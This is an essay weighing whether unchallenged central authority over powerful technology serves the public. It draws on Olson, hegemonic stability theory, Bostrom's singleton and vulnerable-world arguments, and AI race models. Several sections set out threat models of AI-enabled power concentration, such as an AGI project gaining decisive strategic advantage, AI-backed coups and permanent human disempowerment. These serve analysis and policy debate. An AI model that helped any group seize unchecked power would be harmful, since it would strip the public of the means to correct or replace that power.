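# Does unchallenged central authority over powerful technology serve the public?

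## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Political thinkers have argued for centuries about whether those in power serve the public better when their position is secure or when others can challenge them. On one view, a ruler who fears no rival is free to govern well, while one who might soon lose everything will plunder and repress. On the opposing view, people with power look after others mainly when someone can stop, punish or replace them. Writers have applied both views to kings and dictators, to states that dominate their neighbours and to governments with a monopoly on some technology. They now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies and governments control the strongest systems.

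The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made an early argument for undivided power in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that everyone who governs also has a private interest, and usually puts it first when it conflicts with the public interest. The public therefore does best where the two interests are most closely aligned. Hobbes thought they coincide in a monarchy, because a king's riches, power and honour arise only from the riches, strength and reputation of his subjects.

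The American blogger Curtis Yarvin added rulers' fear of being overthrown to the argument. In *Against political freedom*, Yarvin (2007) compared totalitarian states to organised crime. In his account, the dictator heads a pyramid of criminals, some of whom want his job, so everyone with power takes what he can while he can. He thought a state that nobody could overthrow would have no reason to care what its residents said or wrote. The economist Mancur Olson reached a related conclusion from a ruler's interest in future revenue.

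### Two versions of the claim

The claim is that an authority acts in the public interest only when nobody contests its power. An authority here is whoever can decide how people use a technology or a territory and enforce that decision. It may be a government, a leading state, a company or a joint body. A rival is an actor able to defeat, replace or overtake the authority. An authority is contested if it faces a serious rival and secure if it does not.

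"Only when" introduces a necessary condition, which is much weaker than a guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the example of water and oxygen, which human life needs. Many places have both but no people living there. Similarly, every public-spirited authority could need security, while many selfish ones have it too.

The slogan covers two claims. The necessity claim is that an authority serves the public only if it is secure, so a contested authority does not serve the public. The sufficiency claim is that if an authority is secure, it will serve the public. Neither implies the other. People slide from necessity to sufficiency because the usual proposal is to give the dangerous technology to one owner and keep everyone else away from it. That proposal needs some assurance about how the owner will behave, which the necessity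 claim does not provide.

| | Serves the public | Does not serve the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure authority | Fits both claims | Refutes the sufficiency claim |
| Contested authority | Refutes the necessity claim | Fits both claims |

A cruel tyrant whom nobody could remove counts against the sufficiency claim but not the necessity claim. A benevolent ruler without rivals is consistent with both claims but gives little support to the necessity claim, which is about how contested authorities behave.

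Both claims are hard to defend if they are meant to hold without exception. Britain's government in 1940 faced a rival bent on defeating it, and few people would say that it had stopped serving the British public. It is more useful to test whether authorities serve the public better, or more often, the more secure they are. A single counterexample cannot refute that claim. The useful evidence comes from comparing authorities, ideally the same one before and after it gained or lost a rival, as when the United States lost its Soviet rival in 1991.

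Even if the version of degree is true, it does not settle what to do. Suppose contested authorities serve the public one time in ten and secure ones five times in ten. Security could still be the worse choice, because a secure authority's failures might do more harm. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) listed what limits the damage when one state among many goes wrong: competitors overtake it, other states intervene, people leave, foreign technology comes in, and more successful societies provide a model for reform. None of these would limit the damage from a bad authority that ruled the whole world.

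Both claims also need a measure of security that does not depend on how the authority behaves. Otherwise a defender of the sufficiency claim can answer any example of a tyrant by saying the tyrant was never truly secure, and no case can count against the claim. Yarvin, writing as Mencius Moldbug, came close to this in a passage reprinted in *Moldbug Sold Out*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He called state terror "a consequence not of absolute primary title, but of insecure primary title", and pointed out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had enemies. Elsewhere he inferred that an authoritarian state with an official religion must have something wrong with it, perhaps weaker military control than its rulers suppose. Opponents can similarly explain away any secure authority that behaves well by crediting some half-visible institution.

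A partial remedy is to choose a measure of security before judging the rulers, such as the number of attempted coups or the share of military spending. But if fear makes rulers cruel, how secure they feel matters more, and these measures may miss that. In Yarvin's account, Stalin and Mao assumed that everyone wanted to kill them until this more or less became true.

### Rivals and checks

A check is a body or rule that can block or punish particular acts of an authority without replacing it, such as a court, an election or a right of inspection. A town's water company has checks even though it has no rival. Nobody else has pipes under the street, but inspectors test the water, a regulator limits the bills and customers can sue. A gang that collects protection money may have a rival that wants the same street, but neither gang is subject to checks. The shopkeepers have no inspector or court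 to turn to, and the second gang would probably only demand money from them too.

Like the gang, the rulers of Yarvin's totalitarian states had rivals and hardly any checks. Their record therefore provides little evidence about rulers who have both rivals and checks. Yarvin himself conceded that two-party states do better than one-party states, because neither party can openly take the state's revenue for itself.

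An election changes the people in an office, but the office keeps its powers and duties. It therefore makes more sense to class elections as a check on the government and to keep the word "rival" for someone like a general who is planning a coup, even though the leader of the opposition is a prime minister's rival in the ordinary sense.

If "nobody contests its power" excludes only rivals, a secure authority can still answer to courts, voters and inspectors, and the claim is compatible with constitutional government. If the phrase also excludes checks, the claim is a defence of absolute rule. Some of its defenders think the milder reading is unstable. Yarvin argued that people who share power will struggle until one side prevails, so every serious check is a potential rival. Yet in his own design for a state, shareholders elect a board that can dismiss the chief executive. *Moldbug Sold Out*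 points out that the design also includes a patchwork of city-states between which people and capital can move freely. Even this very radical plan for secure rule therefore relies partly on a check, the board, and on something close to rivals, the neighbouring cities.

Critics of concentrated power have the reverse worry, that checks may not last once an authority has no rivals. *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, warns that power-seeking people in positions of authority might remove safeguards that others had put in place. The water company obeys its regulator because a state can enforce the regulator's decisions. Nobody can enforce decisions against an authority that no one can defeat, unless its power depends on people who could refuse to cooperate.

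An authority can also be secure at one level and contested at another. A dictator with no opponents at home may have a stronger neighbour, and a company that has beaten all its competitors still lives under a government that could seize it. A case tests the claim only if it is clear which level is meant.

### Whose interest counts

"The public" has no fixed membership. A government's decisions can affect foreigners, who cannot vote it out even if its own citizens can. While King Leopold II reigned in Belgium under a constitution and a parliament, he also ruled the Congo as his private possession. His agents there imposed forced labour with enormous loss of life, and the Congolese had no vote or parliament to use against him. Judging Leopold only by how he treated the Belgians would leave out most of what he did with power.

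People disagree about how widely control of AI should be shared. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on what might follow if one AI project came to dominate the world, favours control by a coalition of democracies over control by all countries. One reason it gives is that moving from one person in charge to a hundred million people with representation is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. Another is that most of the beings who matter morally, such as future people and animals, would have no vote under either arrangement.

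The arithmetic shows how many people would have a voice, but not how they would treat everyone else. Forethought therefore wants countries outside the coalition to receive major benefits and credible assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty. Whether a secure authority would keep those assurances is the original question applied to foreigners.

### What would count as serving the public

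An authority's conduct is easier to judge than its motives, which are hard to observe. On Hobbes's account motives also hardly matter, because a king who enriches his subjects in order to enrich himself has still enriched them. The evidence is the public goods an authority supplies, its restraint in using force, the access it gives to others, and the rules it obeys itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines a public good as non-rivalrous (one person's use leaves no less for anyone else) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from using it). National defence is the standard example, and measures against climate change are a global one. Private individuals tend to supply too little of such goods. Suppose a radio station that anyone can hear costs 150, and Bob and Sally each value it at 100. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone,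 he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Each is better off not paying, whatever the other does, so nobody builds a station worth 200 to them together. An authority that can tax them both solves the problem. This is a reason to have an authority, but it doesn't support the claim that the authority must be free of rivals.

Restraint is harder to interpret, because an authority that everyone obeys out of fear rarely needs to shoot. Restraint is informative only when the authority stood to gain from force, had a good chance of success and still held back.

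Access needs its own test because owners can exclude people from much valuable technology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, radio broadcasts were a public good until digital technology made it practical to exclude people. The owner of an AI model can likewise offer it to everyone one year and withdraw it the next. The test should therefore cover who gets access, on what terms, and whether the owner can take it back.

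Whether an authority obeys rules is probably the most demanding test, provided that the rules sometimes go against its interests. Yarvin predicted that a secure state run for profit would keep its promises without anyone forcing it to, because a state that breaks its own laws becomes a frightening place to live and its shares fall. A record of kept and broken promises could support or contradict this prediction.

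These tests can give conflicting results. A dominant state may keep the sea lanes safe for everybody and invade another country in the same year, and averaging the two into one grade would be more misleading than informative.

### Terms for states and for AI

An international order is unipolar when one state is far stronger than every other. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, in *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*, require that the state hold an outsized share of resources and excel in every kind of capability, from population and territory to military strength. By their figures, the United States accounted for 43 percent of the world's defence spending in 2009 and China for 7 percent. They separate this material strength from whether other states follow or accept the strongest one, so unipolarity is a fair measure of how secure a state is against rival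 states.

A hegemon is a dominant state that sets and enforces rules for others. Unlike an empire, it does so without formal control, as the encyclopedia entry *Hegemon and Hegemony* explains. A state can therefore be strong enough to make an order unipolar and still decline to act as a hegemon.

Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy. This is the extreme case of a secure authority. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought that a singleton could end arms races and solve other global coordination problems, but that it could be good, bad or neutral. He therefore rejected the sufficiency claim, while granting that an authority without rivals can do things that competitors cannot.

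Three more terms matter for AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other areas that is large enough to allow complete world domination.

Forethought describes a scenario in which the first project to build AI with general human-level abilities (AGI) becomes a world government in practice, without anyone having chosen one. If the project set off a large enough intelligence explosion, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone checked it. It might then automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army and disarm other powers without bloodshed. Forethought calls this speculative but does not think current evidence can rule it out. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its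 own government starts with far more force and can take it over.

*AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a report on how small groups might seize power, points out that even dictators today rely on other people to stay in power. AI could also remove this check, because an AI workforce could be loyal to its leaders alone. Others see more danger in spreading the technology. The essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that where attack is easier than defence, mutual deterrence breaks down as the number of armed parties grows, so some central authority has to control dangerous systems before anyone distributes them.

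The question concerns the present as well as the future. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), private firms already make decisions of constitutional weight on schedules that the public neither sets nor sees. The essay also objects that "Benevolent dictatorship is still dictatorship". For anyone who accepts this, living at another's discretion is a harm in itself, so no record of good conduct could answer the objection.

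A wrong answer might also be impossible to correct. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as the lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. People could remain alive, and even prosperous, after such a loss.

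## The case that a secure ruler serves the public

Mancur Olson, himself a democrat, worked out why a secure ruler might look after his subjects. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) begins with a remark he came across as a student. A monarchist in a poor Italian village had said that monarchy was the best form of government because the king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, "when the wiring is wrong, he fixes it". Olson accepted that an owner has a reason to keep his property productive, and he wanted to know how far that reason goes.

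### Why a bandit would settle down

Olson begins by arguing that people produce little unless someone keeps the peace, and that large populations cannot arrange this by agreement. Order is a public good, so people are tempted to leave others to provide it, as Bob and Sally were with their radio station. The temptation is weaker in a band of fifty or a hundred people, where each family gets a good share of the benefit and can see whether the others do their part. In a society of a million, each person gets about a millionth of the benefit. Olson concluded that no large society has ever obtained order through a social contract, and that government came from the people who could organise the most violence.

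Suppose several armed gangs, which Olson called "roving bandits", roam a territory. None of them has a reason to leave anything behind, because the next gang would take it. People stop growing and saving what others can steal, and soon there is little left to take. A leader does better if he seizes the territory, keeps the other gangs out and takes only part of every harvest. He becomes a "stationary bandit", and he or his descendants will probably call themselves kings. His victims keep the rest of what they produce, so they have a reason to plant and build. He protects them from murder and theft because they are his income, and he pays for other public goods when these raise his takings by more than they cost.

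The idea came to Olson while he was reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country. Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily, but he also used his army against bandits and defeated a large roving band led by White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits.

Olson called a ruler's stake in the output of the whole society an encompassing interest, and the size of that stake determines how much the ruler will spend on public goods. If he collects a third of any rise in national income, he will keep spending until the last unit adds only three units to that income, because his third of the three just repays him. Further spending would still benefit the country, but he would lose money on it.

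The ruler also has to expect to stay in power long enough to collect future taxes. If he has decades ahead of him, he gains more from taxing a mill every year than from seizing it. If he expects to last only a year, he does better to seize any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, default on his debts and print money, since someone else will have to deal with the inflation. In the extreme case, he has the same incentives as a roving bandit. A rival can have this effect without threatening his throne. Olson noted that when war makes a ruler unsure where his borders will lie, he plans less far ahead for any territory he might lose.

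### An imaginary country

Suppose a country produces 100 units a year without taxes, and 100(1 − t) when the tax rate is t. The ruler's revenue is then 100t(1 − t). He gets nothing when the rate is zero, or when it is 100 percent and nobody works. His revenue peaks at 25 units, when the rate is 50 percent and output is 50 units.

A ruler who taxes output at 50% receives half of any extra output, so he pays for a public good only if each unit spent adds at least 2 units of output. A canal that costs 10 and adds 15 would be good for the country, but he does not build it because he would get back only 7.5.

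Suppose the ruler can either tax his subjects each year or seize everything they own, which yields 100 once and leaves nothing to tax afterwards. If he survives in power from each year to the next with probability p, taxing yields 25 this year, an expected 25p next year, 25p² the year after, and so on. The total is 25/(1 − p), which is more than 100 when p is above 0.75, or when his expected reign is longer than four years. Taxing yields an expected total of 250 at p = 0.9 but only 50 at p = 0.5, where he does better to seize everything. A rival who cuts the ruler's chance of surviving each year in power from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore gives him a reason to seize everything, although he is no greedier than before.

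Above 0.75, however, extra security does not help his subjects. The ruler taxes them at 50 percent whether he expects to rule for five years or fifty. A longer horizon would help them if the country needed public works that take many years to produce benefits, but it would not lower the tax.

### How much a secure ruler takes

Olson thought the villager's comparison with a house was misleading for this reason. The ruler is more like someone who owns all the wealth in the country, including people's ability to work, and charges a monopoly price for it. He maintains the country but takes as much as he can. He also wants more than palaces, and Olson thought the largest costs of autocrats came from their desire for military power, prestige and more territory.

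Olson argued that a majority in control of the government would take less than a secure ruler, even if its members were just as selfish. Its members also earn money in the market, so when taxes reduce output they lose income as well as tax revenue. Suppose that a group in the imaginary country sets the tax, keeps the revenue and also earns a fixed share of the income left after tax. The larger that share, the lower the group's best tax rate.

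| Who sets the tax | Tax rate chosen | Output | Left for everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A ruler with no market income | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| A group earning a third of market income | 25% | 75 | 37.5 |
| A group earning half of market income | 0% | 100 | 50 |

Olson and the economist Martin McGuire put the theory into mathematical form in 1996. According to McGuire's *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (2015), they found that governments that transfer more income to themselves ordinarily provide fewer public goods. A governing group with a broad enough stake in the private economy makes no transfers to itself and taxes only to pay for public goods.

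McGuire then let people choose how much to work, which the 1996 model had held fixed. In this version, heavy taxation can shrink the tax base so much that an autocrat invests more in public goods than a benevolent government would, to recover some of the loss. This exception weakens the presumption that autocrats invest too little in public goods. Their subjects are still no better off than they would be under the benevolent government, because it could have chosen the autocrat's policy but preferred another.

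McGuire assumes that the king stays in power indefinitely and spends nothing on staying there. His model can therefore show what a perfectly secure ruler would do, but not how much worse an insecure one would be or what it costs to become secure. A king who needs a large secret police to suppress rivals has to pay for it out of the same taxes.

Olson did not think that every democracy would behave like the majority in his theory. A typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's earning capacity, so it has reason to keep pressing for favours until they cost society at least a hundred times what the lobby gains. Many such lobbies could together do more damage than one king. In *An Olsonian puzzle*, the economist Eli Dourado compares 162 countries and estimates that a fully democratic country of average wealth would spend about 37.5 percent of national income through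 government, against 24.5 percent for a fully autocratic one. This counts against Olson's theory less than it appears to, because the total includes public goods, on which he would expect a majority to spend more.

### Promises and heirs

Unlike the subjects in the imaginary country, real subjects worry that the ruler will change his mind, and they invest less when they fear confiscation. An autocrat would like to promise never to seize anything, because more investment would bring him more tax. But nobody can enforce that promise, since an autocrat can by definition overrule any judge. His unchecked power therefore leaves both him and his subjects poorer.

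An absolute ruler's death is a further problem because nobody can be sure who will follow him. An independent body strong enough to install the next ruler could also restrain or remove the present one, so he cannot allow it to exist. Olson thought this uncertainty explained why so many societies accepted hereditary monarchy, although the king's son is almost never the most talented candidate. A known heir makes a fight over the throne less likely and gives the king a reason to care what happens after his death. An old, childless king may plan only for the short term even if he has no rival.

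Olson found no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had all consistently respected their subjects' property and contracts. He wrote that a strong dictator with good policies could produce very fast growth, but that it lasted only for the reigns of one or two dictators. He thought people could count on their rights for generations only in secure democracies. An elected leader may have an even shorter time horizon than a dictator, but the courts that enforce contracts remain when the leader leaves office, so the security Olson valued most comes from the system of government rather than from its leader.

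He also thought that such systems begin when no group is strong enough to impose its will on all the others, as happened after the English civil wars. Each group settled for a Parliament that included them all, and for independent judges and a Bill of Rights to protect it from the rest. In his account, rivals helped to produce these checks, provided that they were evenly matched and too intermixed to divide the country into small tyrannies.

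### When prosperity threatens the ruler

Olson treated a ruler's chances of survival as independent of his policies, so the example takes p as given. The political economist James Robinson dropped this assumption in *When is a State Predatory?* (2001), which models an elite that can invest in roads and other public goods. These goods raise output but also make it easier for people outside the elite to organise and take power. In deciding whether to build a road, the elite therefore weighs the benefits against the money spent plus the extra risk of losing office multiplied by how much worse off it would be out of office.

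The ruler in the earlier example survives each year with probability 0.9 and expects 250 in total revenue. A foreign donor offers him a free road that would raise yearly output from 50 to 60 and his yearly revenue from 25 to 30. The road would also help his opponents gather in the capital, lowering his yearly chance of survival to 0.85. His expected total would fall to 30/0.15, or 200, so he refuses. A weaker ruler, whose chance would fall from 0.5 to 0.45, would accept because his expected total would rise from 50 to about 55. The road would increase the strong ruler's yearly risk of losing power by half, from 0.10 to 0.15, but the weak ruler's by only a tenth, from 0.50 to 0.55. The strong ruler also has more future revenue to lose.

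Robinson found that a larger stake in the economy and a longer horizon can both make policy worse. A larger stake clearly improves policy only when the elite does not fear losing power. This partly supports the case for security, since the ruler in the example would accept the road if it could not endanger him. But it also means that a long, stable reign is poor evidence that a ruler cares about his subjects' interests, because he may have stayed in power by keeping them poor.

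The political scientist Alexandre Debs reached a similar conclusion in *Economic theories of dictatorship* (2010) by looking inside the government. He points out that dictators usually lose power to members of their own regime. A governor who makes his province rich shows that he could run the country. A dictator can prevent this by moving officials around and giving them short, uncertain terms, as rulers did in Mughal India, the Ottoman empire and Mobutu's Zaire. The officials then have a roving bandit's reasons to plunder, even under a stationary ruler. In Debs's models, dictators have good incentives to encourage growth when they are militarily very strong or very weak, and bad ones in between. If that is right, a little more security could make a weak ruler govern worse. Evidence from within states is needed to show how real rulers respond to threats.

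### From kings to dominant states

No world government taxes every country to pay for public goods, so the problem Olson described within societies also arises between them. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the depression of the 1930s was so deep and long because no state took charge. According to Eichengreen and DeLong's *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, he thought the leading state had to keep its market open to goods that others were desperate to sell, lend abroad when the world economy was weak, and lend to banks in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914, but Kindleberger wrote that in 1929 "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't". The United States took on the role after 1945.

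Other scholars developed this into hegemonic stability theory, the theory that an open and stable world economy needs a hegemon. Their usual explanation comes from Olson's earlier work on groups. Suppose that emergency lending costs 10 and is worth 40 to the world, and that countries benefit in proportion to their size. A state with 30 percent of the world economy would gain 12, so it would pay for the lending alone. In a world of ten equal states, each would gain only 4, so none would pay alone.

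Kindleberger himself put more weight on responsibility and sacrifice, which a state would hardly need if it gained as much as it gave up. His main example is also a state that had the means to act but did not. He expected later generations of Americans to be less willing to take on this responsibility. He was most attracted to giving international institutions real authority, although he thought this solution was perhaps the least likely. *On Kindleberger and hegemony* (Meardon, 2014) describes an essay Kindleberger wrote in the 1990s as an attempt to reclaim the theory from the scholars who had developed it.

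The political scientist Duncan Snidal (1985) thought the theory treated two kinds of leader as one. *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* distinguishes a benevolent leader, which supplies public goods to everyone, from a coercive one, which makes weaker states contribute. The coercive leader is close to Olson's stationary bandit. Weaker states may still be better off under it than in disorder, depending on how much it takes from them.

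Snidal also denied that cooperation needs a single leader, because a few large states can act together. Suppose the leading state shrinks from 30 to 20 percent of the world economy while another grows to 20. Each now gains 8 from lending that costs 10, so neither will lend alone, but if they split the cost, each comes out 3 ahead. They may even spend more than the old leader did. Together they receive 40 percent of the benefit, so they gain by spending until the last unit brings the world only 2.5 units, whereas the single leader would have stopped at about 3.3. This is one way to reach Snidal's conclusion that a hegemon's decline can leave the world with a better and fairer outcome. In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) supported that conclusion but considered Snidal's defence of it ill-founded and offered a different model. The two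 states in the example still have to trust each other to pay, a problem a single leader does not have.

### Can the leader gain more by taking?

Hegemonic stability theorists treated free trade as a public good, but a country can exclude others from its market. China, for example, spent a long time trying to get into the World Trade Organization. A very large country may also profit from a tariff, because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep selling there. The political scientist John Conybeare argued that hegemons may therefore have the strongest incentives to exploit weaker nations. On this view, the dominant state resembles Olson's king, who sets the tax rate that maximises his revenue.

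In *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, the political scientist Joanne Gowa (1989) replied that critics of this kind overstated their case. She is sometimes counted among them because she observed that much international cooperation looks like a private good, but she thought a hegemon could hold back out of concern for its long-run reputation. The temptation may also have been small. She cites the economist Donald McCloskey's estimate that nineteenth-century Britain gave up at most 4 percent of national income by choosing free trade over the most profitable tariff. Another economist, Douglas Irwin, put the immediate loss at about half a percent and found that Britain gained overall once he counted the tariff cuts that its example encouraged abroad. If Irwin is right, British free trade is weak evidence of how a dominant state behaves when restraint would make it poorer.

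A reputation restrains a state only if other states can act on it, for instance by taxing that state's exports or trading with one another instead. A hegemon that nobody could hurt would have much less reason to care about its reputation. Gowa's reply is therefore a better defence of a leading state with some competition than of one with none.

Her own main complaint was that the theory neglected politics. Trade makes a partner richer and so able to buy more weapons. A dominant state that worries about future rivals therefore has a reason to open its market to friends and close it to others, even when open trade with everyone would produce more wealth.

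Another answer to the problem of exclusion is that states can make a good public on purpose. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, take up this point from the political scientist Kenneth Oye. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, each member of the trading system gives every other member the best terms it gives to anyone. Some small countries take advantage of this and offer little in return. The large ones tolerate it because bargaining separately with every country would be more work. A hundred countries would need 4,950 separate treaties. But a state that shares a benefit because excluding others is hard may stop sharing when exclusion becomes easier.

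In Stone and colleagues' model, the leading state proposes each member's contribution, and the others decide whether to join. A very large leader forms a narrow coalition that contributes a lot and builds institutions, while a smaller one forms a broader coalition that contributes less. Participation generally rises as the leader declines. Dominance therefore helps some kinds of cooperation and hinders others. Stone and colleagues also describe the original theory as largely discredited, with little evidence behind it. It was based on two cases, nineteenth-century Britain and the mid-twentieth-century United States, and later tests on trade gave mixed results.

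### What the argument needs

The case for secure rule holds if the ruler expects to last, gains when the public produces more, and could not gain more by seizing what people have. Having no rivals mainly helps him expect to last. Whether he gains from the public's output depends on where his income comes from. A ruler who lives off an oilfield can be safe and have little reason to care whether his subjects prosper, and the same might be true of one whose wealth came from machines that needed no workers. Where seizing pays better than taxing, security can make matters worse because nobody is left to stop the ruler.

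## The case for central control of dangerous technology

Olson's ruler protects his subjects because he lives off them. A more recent argument for central authority is that some inventions may be so destructive that civilisation could not survive if many people had them, so someone must be able to stop everyone else from using them. Even a selfish authority might do this, because the disaster would harm it too.

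### An urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thought people had avoided drawing one through luck rather than care.

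The danger from nuclear weapons has been limited because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagined that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Physics students would soon have worked out how to build a bomb, and no government could have collected all the glass. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Halving their number might reduce the danger by only 5 or 10 percent, since with some weapons a handful of users could cause a catastrophe.

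His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose, and the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People and states also have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he meant anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

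Governments can also be the source of the danger. If either of two nuclear powers could destroy all the other's weapons by striking first, each would have a reason to attack before the other did, even if neither wanted a war. This example is some of the best support for the necessity claim, because rivalry makes ordinary governments dangerous.

Bostrom proposed two remedies. One is preventive policing good enough to catch anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. To show how far this might go, he described a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems watch the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 percent of world output. The other remedy is global governance strong enough to stop states from using such weapons and deal with any state that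 refuses to police its own people. He wrote that, in theory, a single superpower could provide this if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

Bostrom admitted that both remedies could do great harm. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. Bostrom did not say whether the benefits outweigh these harms. He warned against waiting until a black ball appears, since a surveillance system takes years to build and there might be only days of warning. But a system built in advance and left idle would tempt people to use it for something else.

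The argument requires only that an authority be able to prevent a short list of acts that almost everyone opposes. It leaves room for checks on that authority, and even in the Panopticon other people and machines monitor the officers. But it rules out rivals strong enough to refuse to help prevent those acts. The argument therefore supports the necessity claim for some technologies, but not the sufficiency claim, because an authority that could stop every terrorist could also stop every protest.

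### What a race does to caution

Competitors who intend no harm may still cause a disaster by hurrying. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this danger as a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

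A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e), which is se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. Gain and cost balance at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). For µ = 1, it comes to:

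| | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

The race argument for a monopoly is that a team with no rivals would gain nothing by cutting safety, so it would choose s = 1. However, the table shows that two teams can reach zero risk by being less hostile, without either giving up. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could build trust, share discoveries or merge.

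They also found, to their surprise, that knowing more about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing about capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader takes risks when it knows a rival is close behind.

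Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

When every team's capability is public, a large lead allows the leader to be careful. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead of the second team by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. That would give it nearly a 20 percent chance of success, whereas losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3, where the second team could win only by dropping all precautions and causing a certain disaster. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to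 a maximum of 1. Complete safety therefore requires a lead of 1 in this example, but a lead of 0.5 would be enough with half the enmity.

The model is not based on data, and the only disasters it includes are accidents. A team that builds a safe AI and then uses it to rule everyone else counts as a success. Only e can reflect the losers' fear of this outcome, and e stays fixed no matter how much power the winner could gain.

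### Plans for a single project

In 2024 the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take over the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he expected the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and democracies to form a coalition. He argued that no start-up could protect its work from Chinese spies, and that only the government could provide a sane chain of command. According to a summary of his essay published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he expected some government project to start in 2027 or 2028. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by 21 May 2026 there had been no merger, no trillions from Congress and no coordinated coalition, though some of the deadlines were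 still to come.

The idea also had official support in 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Several proposals in 2025 looked at how a national project might work. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a successful one would probably have to prevent unauthorised AI development elsewhere, for example by absorbing friendly projects and blocking adversaries. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) called for speed in competing with China, but also for controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. It noted that traditional checks and balances were not designed for so much concentrated power.

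Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared a private project, a national one and one that the United States would run with allies and companies. He thought that training frontier models would soon cost tens of billions of dollars, leaving only the largest companies and states able to compete. He preferred the allied project, which he ranked first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding harmful races and resisting misuse. He ranked the national project first for security against theft but last for peacefulness, avoiding races and resisting misuse. He ranked private projects first only for feasibility, because they already existed.

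These rankings are Belfield's judgements, offered as a contribution to an open debate. His closest model for the allied project was the F-35 fighter programme, which is notorious for delays and cost overruns. He excluded China because he thought a joint project with it was neither feasible nor desirable. The allied plan would therefore reduce the number of Western competitors but leave the main foreign one in place.

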